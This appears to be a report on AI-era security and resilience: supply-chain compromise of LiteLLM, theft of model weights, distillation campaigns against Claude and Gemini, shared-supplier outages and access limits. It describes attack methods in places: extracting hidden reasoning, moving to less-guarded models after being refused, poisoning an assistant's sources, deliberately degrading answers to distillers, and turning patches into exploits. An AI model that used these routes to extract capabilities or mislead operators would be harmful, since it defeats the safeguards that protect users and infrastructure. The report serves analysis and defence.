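A propagandist may want false claims to appear in as many chatbot answers as possible, which requires no trigger. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to the company's test questions.

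Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a much smaller effect later that year, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Only 5% of the answers they collected repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually with a warning. They concluded that chatbots mostly cite these sites when a narrow topic lacks better sources. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so neither test shows that the propaganda got into a model's training data. If it came from a search, the developer could block the websites without retraining the model.

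### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

An attacker can also tamper with the ordinary software around a model. LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in the same way. It often runs on machines that hold the secret keys for those services. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces how a group called TeamPCP reached it in five days in March 2026:

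1. On 19 March the attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, a tool that developers use to scan software for flaws. It copied passwords and keys from the machines that ran it.
2. Over the next four days they used stolen access to put malicious code into dozens of other packages, some of which stole more credentials.
3. On 24 March they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which programmers download packages for the Python language. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) considers it likely that they got in through the Trivy compromise.
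4. One version ran the attackers' code when a program used a certain part of LiteLLM. The other ran it whenever Python started, even in programs that had nothing to do with LiteLLM.
5. The code sent passwords and keys to the attackers and installed a program that kept checking for further instructions. Where it could, it spread to other machines in the same cluster.

A careful programmer could have installed the malicious code, because it came from the real project's page under its real name. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 97 million a month, or 135,000 an hour, though this includes repeated downloads by automated systems, and gives an early estimate of 500,000 stolen credentials. By August, OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) counted more than 2,500 affected organisations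 and 434,000 affected pipelines, the automated processes that build and test software. None of these figures measures how many of the stolen credentials the attackers used.

Mercor, a start-up, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM, but claims that its customers' datasets had leaked remained unconfirmed (Fortune, 2026). *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and describes a lawsuit affecting more than 40,000 people. These reports are about theft, but an intruder who could alter a contractor's files might also be able to poison fine-tuning data.

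Stolen keys to AI services are valuable in themselves. Anthropic describes criminals who stole one organisation's key and used it for about three weeks to attack others, at the victim's expense and under its name.

Uninstalling LiteLLM was not enough to recover, so Datadog advised victims to replace every key the malicious code could have reached, rebuild critical systems from clean copies, and "pin" their packages, which means installing only a fixed version until somebody approves a newer one. Pinning would have kept the malicious versions out, but it delays genuine security updates. The NCSC wants organisations to patch within hours, so a small utility has to decide quickly whether a new version is a genuine fix or malicious.

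### Copying the weights

A trained model is a set of files, and copying them can be quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in just over two hours. If the developer limits traffic out of the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, the same transfer takes about three months, which gives staff much longer to notice the theft.

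In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees. They defined five security levels by the strongest attackers that a developer could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals making opportunistic attempts.
3. Organised criminal groups and insiders.
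4. Leading states' hacking agencies in their standard operations.
5. The most capable states when the theft is a top priority.

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues thought level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from governments. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stricter security, including limits on outgoing traffic. The company aimed to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not a state that targeted it specifically, which corresponds roughly to level 3. Outsiders can't easily tell which level any leading developer reaches today, because publishing details of its defences would help attackers.

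Weights can also leak without a break-in. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and somebody posted them online within about a week.

Google wrote in February 2026 that during the previous year it had seen no direct attacks on leading models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. This is only mildly reassuring, since a successful thief would try to leave no trace. Google did report many attempts to copy its models' capabilities without accessing the weights.

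### Learning from a model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". The developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, and adjusts the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce the same text. For a question x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the loss

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

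where p is the probability the student gives to each token after seeing the question and the answer so far. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. At 90% it adds only 0.1. The developer never needs the teacher's weights, and the student may have a completely different design.

The student learns much more from the teacher's reasoning, which shows how to solve similar problems, than from a final answer such as "42". Leading developers therefore hide or summarise their models' reasoning, and distillers try to get the models to write it out. Distillers can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts.

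Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Google sells tools for doing it. A single question from a distiller can look like any other customer's, so Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) looks for patterns across requests, such as tens of thousands of similar requests about one narrow skill from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Illicit distillation uses the same training method as the legitimate kind, but Anthropic defined it in September as a covert, industrial-scale campaign carried out without authorisation.

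### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026 Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini model reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning. It attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, without naming any.

Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is fewer than 700 per account, so many of the accounts may have looked unremarkable on their own. While MiniMax was still collecting data, Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to it. Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September:

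| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No new count |

The table can't give a growth rate because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at detection. Some of the exchanges were requests from customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek. Anthropic says the two companies secretly forwarded these to Claude, showed customers the replies, and kept some of the exchanges for training. One DeepSeek customer exposed working passwords for a Russian government database this way. These customers' confidential data went to a foreign company without their knowledge, although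 Google had written that distillation does not typically put average users at risk.

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly by the next day, according to *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (Free Press Journal, 2026). When Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, Alibaba did not answer a Chinese state newspaper's request for comment before publication, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

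China's commerce ministry has defended the companies, calling the accusations groundless and describing distillation as "a normal technical and commercial issue" and something American companies also do, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry had made a similar argument after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* notes that the ministry flatly denied the distillation while calling the practice widespread in both countries.

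Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several outside researchers also found the evidence about Kimi K3 lacking. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) gave more detail in a joint advisory that September, naming six companies and calling distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

Some of the advisory's dates are hard to believe. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, months after R1 came out. According to the advisory, Moonshot also used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, although Fable 5 had been available for less than seven weeks when K3 appeared. That could be enough time for a last round of fine-tuning, but probably not much more.

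Large-scale distillation very likely took place, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported it and Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers. It is much less certain how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation. Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate because it supports chip export controls and wants to show that Chinese progress does not prove the controls useless.

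### A security threat or a commercial dispute

People who want to restrict access to powerful models worry that a copy will have the abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation could pass on dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with them too. If outsiders confirmed this, blocking dangerous questions would not be enough to keep those abilities out of a copy.

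Distillation can copy only what users can get a model to output. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the public. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. It then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which it considered easier targets. Limiting a model's release therefore gives some protection against distillation but none against theft of the weights, so weight theft is the more serious threat to that policy.

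Others see distillation mainly as a dispute between competitors. Google calls it a form of intellectual property theft. But a Chinese specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough for a lawsuit. This may be why the American companies have lobbied governments instead of suing. An industry letter from July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asks for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction and opposes sweeping restrictions on distillation. OpenAI later signed it (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). In September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*), which is consistent with signing the letter if OpenAI objects to unauthorised copying and not to distillation itself.

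Critics also point out that AI companies trained their own models on other people's work. Lichtenberg (2026) notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. This weakens the company's moral complaint, but it doesn't affect whether an unguarded copy would help someone make a weapon. Independent testers could check that by training two versions of the same student model, one with exchanges like those the distillers collected and one without, and comparing their dangerous abilities.

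Some proposed defences could harm honest customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful, in effect deliberately poisoning any model trained on it. A hospital that sends thousands of similar requests might look like a distiller. It would notice at once if the developer blocked its account and could complain, but it might rely on slightly worse answers for months without realising.

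## What fails when essential services depend on AI

A hospital's AI can fail without anyone attacking it. The supplier may have a fault, or the model may misread a scan that every other copy would also misread. Staff may have forgotten how to do the work themselves, and automated systems may trigger one another's actions before anyone can step in. But people and ordinary software fail too, so AI makes a service more fragile only if these failures cause more harm than the AI prevents.

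### Ten hospitals and one supplier

Suppose each of ten hospitals loses its scheduling system on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten lose it on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, so this will practically never happen. If they all rent the system from one supplier and every failure comes from a fault at that supplier, the average number of failures is the same, but all ten hospitals lose the system together on 1% of days.

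| | Separate systems | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals affected per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Days a year with at least one hospital affected | 35 | 3.7 |
| Days a year with all ten affected | Practically none | 3.7 |

If one of ten hospitals has a system failure, it can send patients to the other nine, but this isn't possible when all ten fail together. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals affected, so that ten failures on one day do 100 times as much harm as one. The expected harm is then about nine times as high when the hospitals share a supplier as when each runs its own system. A shared supplier that failed only a ninth as often would make up for this, and a large company may well be that much more reliable than a small hospital's own server room.

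Even if the shared supplier causes only a tenth of each hospital's failures, all ten hospitals still fail together on 0.1% of days, or about once every three years.

### When a shared supplier goes down

The best-known failure of this kind was caused by a faulty software update, not by AI. The security company CrowdStrike sent out the update on 19 July 2024, and it affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new rule for detecting attacks checked 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. Tests had missed the mismatch because earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st place. When the new rule checked that place, the program read past the end of its list and crashed the computer.

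A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million machines. The update changed detection rules that were separate from the company's AI, but an AI supplier that replaces a model for all its customers at once takes a similar risk. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to small groups of machines first. If it had sent the faulty update to 1% of those 8.5 million machines and then stopped, only 85,000 would have been affected.

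Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, remotely checked whether US hospitals' internet services were responding and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but some took more than two days, partly because staff had to repair each computer by hand. The remote checks could not show whether patients were harmed or whether staff found another way to work.

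On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble during the same few hours. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but that it is unusual for all three to fail at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem and OpenAI a routing error.

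Nobody has confirmed a common cause for the overlapping outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. But Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*), so two competing suppliers can depend on the same data centre owner. A utility that kept Grok as a backup for Claude might not know this. CircleID, a news site about internet infrastructure, pointed out in *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* that separate failures that happen at the same time can cause much the same problems as a shared one.

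Data centres can also suffer physical damage. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon divides each region into at least three zones so that the others can take over when one fails. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, reports that the attack disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once. Several banks, payment platforms and the ride-hailing app Careem had outages. Some customers could not switch to data centres abroad because the law required them to keep their data in the country.

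*Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) described the disruption as localised and limited compared with earlier software faults that had affected Amazon's customers worldwide. That was true for customers elsewhere, but the Emirati banks were still affected. Amazon's zones are within 100 kilometres of each other, which is usually far enough apart to stop a fire or power cut from affecting more than one, but not a drone campaign. Physical repairs also take much longer than software fixes. At the end of April, Amazon still expected recovery to take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026).

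### One model's blind spot

Services that share a model can fail together even when all the computers are working. If ten hospitals use a model that misses a certain rare tumour, a patient who seeks a second opinion at another of them may get the same wrong answer. Researchers call this dependence on one algorithm monoculture.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than each of the people it replaces. For example, suppose two water utilities each hire one of the same three applicants, only one of whom is good, and a coin toss decides which utility chooses first. Each utility's managers, judging independently, rank the good applicant first 50% of the time, while an AI does so 60% of the time. When the managers or the AI are wrong, the good applicant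 is equally likely to come second or third. The good applicant is hired about 81% of the time if the managers choose, but only 80% of the time if both utilities use the AI, because the second utility then relies on the same ranking as the first instead of making an independent judgment.

If both utilities rely on their managers, one of them hires the good applicant 81% of the time. If both use the AI, this falls to 80%, because the utility that chooses second gets the AI's second choice instead of a fresh opinion. Neither utility has a reason to prevent this small loss, because each improves its own chances by using the AI, whatever the other does. The loss would disappear if the AI were right 63% of the time.

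Buying models from different companies may protect essential services less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the mistakes were random, two wrong answers would match only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

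*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Some answers may have been in the models' training data, which makes the exact figures less reliable.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a further problem. Models may agree simply because some questions are easy and others hard. Suppose half the questions are easy, and two models get all of those right but each independently get only 60% of the hard ones right. Each model is then right 80% of the time. If we ignored difficulty, we would expect both to be wrong on 4% of questions, but they are both wrong on 8%, even though neither influenced the other.

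When a hospital's AI models all make the same mistake, the harm is the same whether the case was hard or the models share a flaw from their training, but the remedy differs. If the case was hard, another model may not help, and doctors may need to order another test. If the models share a flaw, a differently trained model could catch the mistake. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research in which equally accurate models often disagreed about individual people, so a service may be able to get a useful second opinion without accepting a less accurate model.

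### When people have to take over

Staff can't take over from a failed AI system if they have lost the skill to do the job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the most difficult situations while taking away their practice. More reliable technology can make this worse, because operators who take over only once every five years don't stay in practice as they would if the system failed every week.

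In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found possible evidence that using AI can erode doctors' skills. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without it, the rate was 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This was not a randomised trial, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain some or all of the fall.

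People can also fail while the AI is running, by accepting its suggestions even when there is good reason to doubt them. This tendency is called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. A hospital that relies on a doctor to catch the AI's mistakes may therefore have much less protection than it expects.

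Automated services sometimes fail because too few skilled people are available to help them. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. The blackout also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and remote workers need a connection to the cars to help them.

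Over 1,500 robotaxis stalled during a blackout in San Francisco, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases, according to the city's transport authority, SFCTA. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. An article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so freeing one could mean moving another first.

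A sudden rise in requests can leave a backup team too small. As an illustration with invented staffing figures, suppose 50 remote workers can each answer one request a minute. If 1,500 cars each ask for help once every two hours, the team gets 12.5 requests a minute and can handle them. If a blackout makes each car ask every ten minutes, the team gets 150 requests a minute, and the backlog grows by 100 every minute. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car.

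### Failures that spread too quickly for people

Long before today's AI models, automated trading in financial markets failed too quickly for anyone to work out what was happening. On 6 May 2010, a fund's computer program began selling US share-index futures worth $4.1 billion. According to the US market regulators' report, other traders' programs then bought and resold the same contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Prices stopped falling after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

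A similar failure occurred in Amazon's cloud in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that several copies of a program maintained the internet addresses for a database that many other services depended on. One copy was running late and replaced the newest list of addresses with an old one. A second copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that old list. Other services could no longer find the database, and engineers had to repair the mistake because the software could not.

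Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14. When the database came back, a system that managed physical servers tried to renew its connections with so many of them that requests expired before it could process them. More work piled up, and engineers had no established procedure for this situation. Later, automatic health checks wrongly flagged working equipment as faulty and removed it from service, until engineers switched off the automatic removal.

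AI agents could make such chain reactions harder to predict. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, that failures can spread through shared models and data. A map of pipes and power lines would not show these connections.

Amazon is adding a limit on how much equipment one of its load balancers can remove when health checks fail. An ambulance service could similarly limit how many crews its agent may redirect within ten minutes. Such limits don't require anyone to predict the particular mistake, but they can slow a correct response to an emergency.

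### Where AI makes decisions and where it advises

Power, water and health care services still use AI mostly for advice, although there is no complete public record of its uses. The table gives typical examples.

| Service | AI helps staff to | AI acts on its own in some systems to |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Forecast demand, wind and sunshine | Trade electricity stored in batteries |
| Water | Find leaks and plan pumping | Adjust pumps within set limits |
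| Hospitals | Check scans and draft notes | Screen for diabetic eye disease |
| Finance | Assess loans and write reports | Block suspicious payments and trade shares |

Conventional controllers, which follow fixed rules, still operate most valves and switches. Finance has gone furthest in letting AI make decisions. Even there, firms in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority reported that only 2% of their AI uses were fully autonomous, though 55% involved some automated decision-making. Agents have improved a great deal since, so these figures may be out of date.

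In December 2025 CISA, Australia's cyber agency and partners in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advised operators not to let language models make safety decisions, to keep people responsible for the plant, and to make sure they can run it without AI. They also warned that staff who rely on AI may lose their manual skills. An operator can protect the control network by sending data out to the AI without giving the AI inbound access.

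An AI system that only gives advice can in effect control a decision if nobody has time to question it. Thapa and colleagues imagine an electricity company whose AI assistant reads manuals, maintenance records and suppliers' notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching operation. A tired operator with incomplete information accepts it because it seems to follow procedure. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which delays the recovery. The operator made the final decision but had no practical way to check the recommendation.

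### What regulators are doing about dependence

Financial regulators have been studying shared suppliers for several years. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board warned about reliance on a few suppliers and said that similar models might lead institutions to make similar trades. The British survey found that a third of AI uses came from outside suppliers. The three most commonly named suppliers made up 44% of firms' answers for models and 73% for cloud services.

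In November 2025, the European Union's financial supervisors named 19 critical technology suppliers that they can now oversee directly. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developers. Britain has similar powers, but the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained in January 2026 that the government had not yet used them on any supplier. The committee also asked regulators to test how banks would cope with an AI-related shock. Such a test could reveal that several banks plan to switch to the same backup, which no bank could discover by running its own test.

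In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees issued a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, including at Airbnb and DoorDash. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* reports that the chairs consider this use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want Chinese models kept out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want more American open models to be developed.

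A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, has an outage or falls out with the hospital's government. But if researchers find a backdoor in the model, nobody can fix every copy centrally. Replacing a Chinese open model with a rented American one would remove some of the House chairs' worries but expose the hospital to outages like those of 3 September. An American open model would avoid both those worries and the outages, if it was good enough and somebody had checked it properly.

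### Failures that AI prevents

The best argument for relying on AI is that it prevents many ordinary failures. Soleymanjahi and colleagues reviewed 44 randomised trials in a 2024 paper in *Annals of Internal Medicine* and found that doctors detected adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it.

That gain of eight percentage points is larger than the six-point fall in the Polish study. If AI always added eight points when it was available and doctors did six points worse when it was not, patients would still benefit on average unless the AI was missing from more than 57% of colonoscopies. This comparison is crude because the studies involved different doctors and patients, but no hospital's AI is out of service that often. Loss of skill is a much stronger objection to using AI in work where one bad day can be disastrous, such as running a reservoir or dispatching ambulances.

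Robotaxis also work better on ordinary days than in emergencies. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with human driving and found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injuries. The company has an interest in the result, but even a much smaller improvement would prevent many injuries. Yet Waymo's cars blocked emergency vehicles during the blackout, when hundreds of them needed help at once. A city could keep most of the safety benefit by requiring enough remote staff and a reliable way for firefighters to move a stalled car.

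Hospitals use CrowdStrike's software to stop attackers, and a ransomware attack can disrupt a hospital for weeks. Removing the software would have avoided the faulty update but left hospitals more exposed to such attacks. Releasing updates in stages reduces the risk from faulty updates and keeps the protection.

AI probably reduces everyday failures in some services while making rare, widespread ones more likely. Whether this is better overall depends mostly on how well each service can run without AI.

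### Records and experiments that are missing

Tully and colleagues note that the United States has no public monitoring system for critical hospital technology, although it has long had such systems for disease outbreaks. Governments could require essential services to report every serious failure, whether or not AI was involved. Each report would identify the supplier and the data centre, and record how long the service was down, who else was affected and whether staff managed to take over.

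Researchers could then compare similar services with and without AI, counting the total hours lost and the number of services that failed together. Suppliers would also have to tell regulators, in confidence if necessary, which data centres and other companies they depend on.

Experiments could measure how much skill people lose by relying on AI. Researchers could randomly assign endoscopists to work with AI every day, with AI on all but one day a week, or without it, and test them all without AI after a year. If only the first group got worse, one day a week without AI would be enough to prevent the loss. Water utilities could run similar trials on a simulator, where mistakes would not affect the real water supply.

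## Whether limits on access work, and what they cost

Limits on powerful models can fail because attackers get round them, or because they keep out people who would have used the models for defence. AI companies now use six main kinds:

| Limit | What the company does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans | Closes the accounts of people it catches misusing a model | They open new accounts, steal a customer's key or change supplier |
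| Identity checks | Finds out who users are before giving them access | Criminals use a stolen identity or a front company |
| Verified access | Gives approved defenders a model that refuses less | An approved employee misuses it, or an intruder takes over the employee's account |
| Delayed release | Gives selected organisations a model before the public | A rival releases an equally good model first |
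| Removal of training data | Leaves out material on a dangerous subject | The model learns the skill from related material, or somebody trains it back in |
| Secrecy of weights | Keeps the model on its own servers | A thief copies the files, or a competitor imitates the answers |

Account bans did not stop Mali's government from moving its surveillance platform to other models. Open-weight models are the hardest case for all these limits, because bans and identity checks on one model achieve little once anyone can download an equally good one.

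### How far behind the open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first scored as well as each open model on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

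Open models seem to lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average general lag since January 2026 at four months, but found in October that the best open model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. In July AISI had estimated four to seven months.

On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi had matched Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three simulated networks. Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 from the public, but about five months later anyone could download Kimi. Neither model completed the hardest network. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so the testers did not need a jailbreak. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*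 (2026).

These lags depend on what counts as the leading model. Raschka includes only models the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If every leading company stopped releasing models for six months, open models would appear to catch up on his measure even if the private models were improving just as fast.

The attackers of autumn 2026 mostly did not use the best models. The ARTEX systems that the FBI examined usually ran on DeepSeek's cheap, downloadable models, so limits on closed models could not have stopped those attacks. Supporters of limits can argue that the attackers used only old techniques and might have done more harm with a model like Mythos. The incidents are consistent with both interpretations.

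### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

Moonshot tried to make its open model, Kimi, less useful to hackers before publishing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Kimi kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its later training. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

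Moonshot then tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Each version had three attempts at every task. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

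Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker could probably make up most of the difference by trying more times. If the attempts were independent, five attempts with the released model would succeed about 94% of the time, although the model may never solve some of the tasks it failed. The improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro was about five times as large as the reduction from removing the data.

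Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so a criminal who finds Kimi too weak at hacking could use DeepSeek instead. Moonshot's rule is that its open-weight models should not advance what AI can do in hacking, and it says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A developer can follow that rule and still release a model that does great damage, as long as another developer's model is better at hacking.

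The experiment is still useful because few developers have published such a comparison. It suggests that hacking ability is hard to separate from programming ability. Removing dangerous biology knowledge might affect ordinary users less, since programming help rarely requires virology, but Moonshot's test provides no evidence about that.

### What a few months buy

Suppose AI lets defenders find a set of flaws and publish patches on the day they get access to a restricted model. Attackers get an equally good model two, four or six months later. The table shows the share of machines still vulnerable at that point, depending on how quickly their owners patch. The 87 days in the second row is the median time to patch that Moody's found for flaws attackers were already exploiting.

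| Time owners take to patch half their machines | After 2 months | After 4 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5% | 0.3% | Under 0.1% |
| 87 days | 62% | 38% | 24% |
| One year | 89% | 80% | 71% |
| They never patch | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A two-month delay could give a software company or a large bank time to protect itself almost completely. A water utility that takes a year to patch half its machines would gain much less, even from a six-month delay, and a supermarket whose refrigeration controllers no longer receive updates would gain nothing. A delay therefore most benefits organisations that were already fairly safe, unless somebody helps the others use the time.

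The calculation is also optimistic because attackers can learn from a patch where a flaw was. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Open-source projects like Firefox put corrected code online before users receive the update, so attackers can start working on an exploit before anyone can install the fix.

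The members of Project Glasswing had Mythos Preview from April 2026, about seven months before Kimi's weights were released. Other organisations benefited only when they installed the members' fixes. For biological weapons, a few months would be too short to fit air filters in public buildings or replace weak screening of DNA orders. Limits on access would have to last for years, which is unlikely unless the developers of open-weight models also hold theirs back.

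### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The aim is to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company also delayed training its next model from November to January. It moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work, and its current models remain available, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

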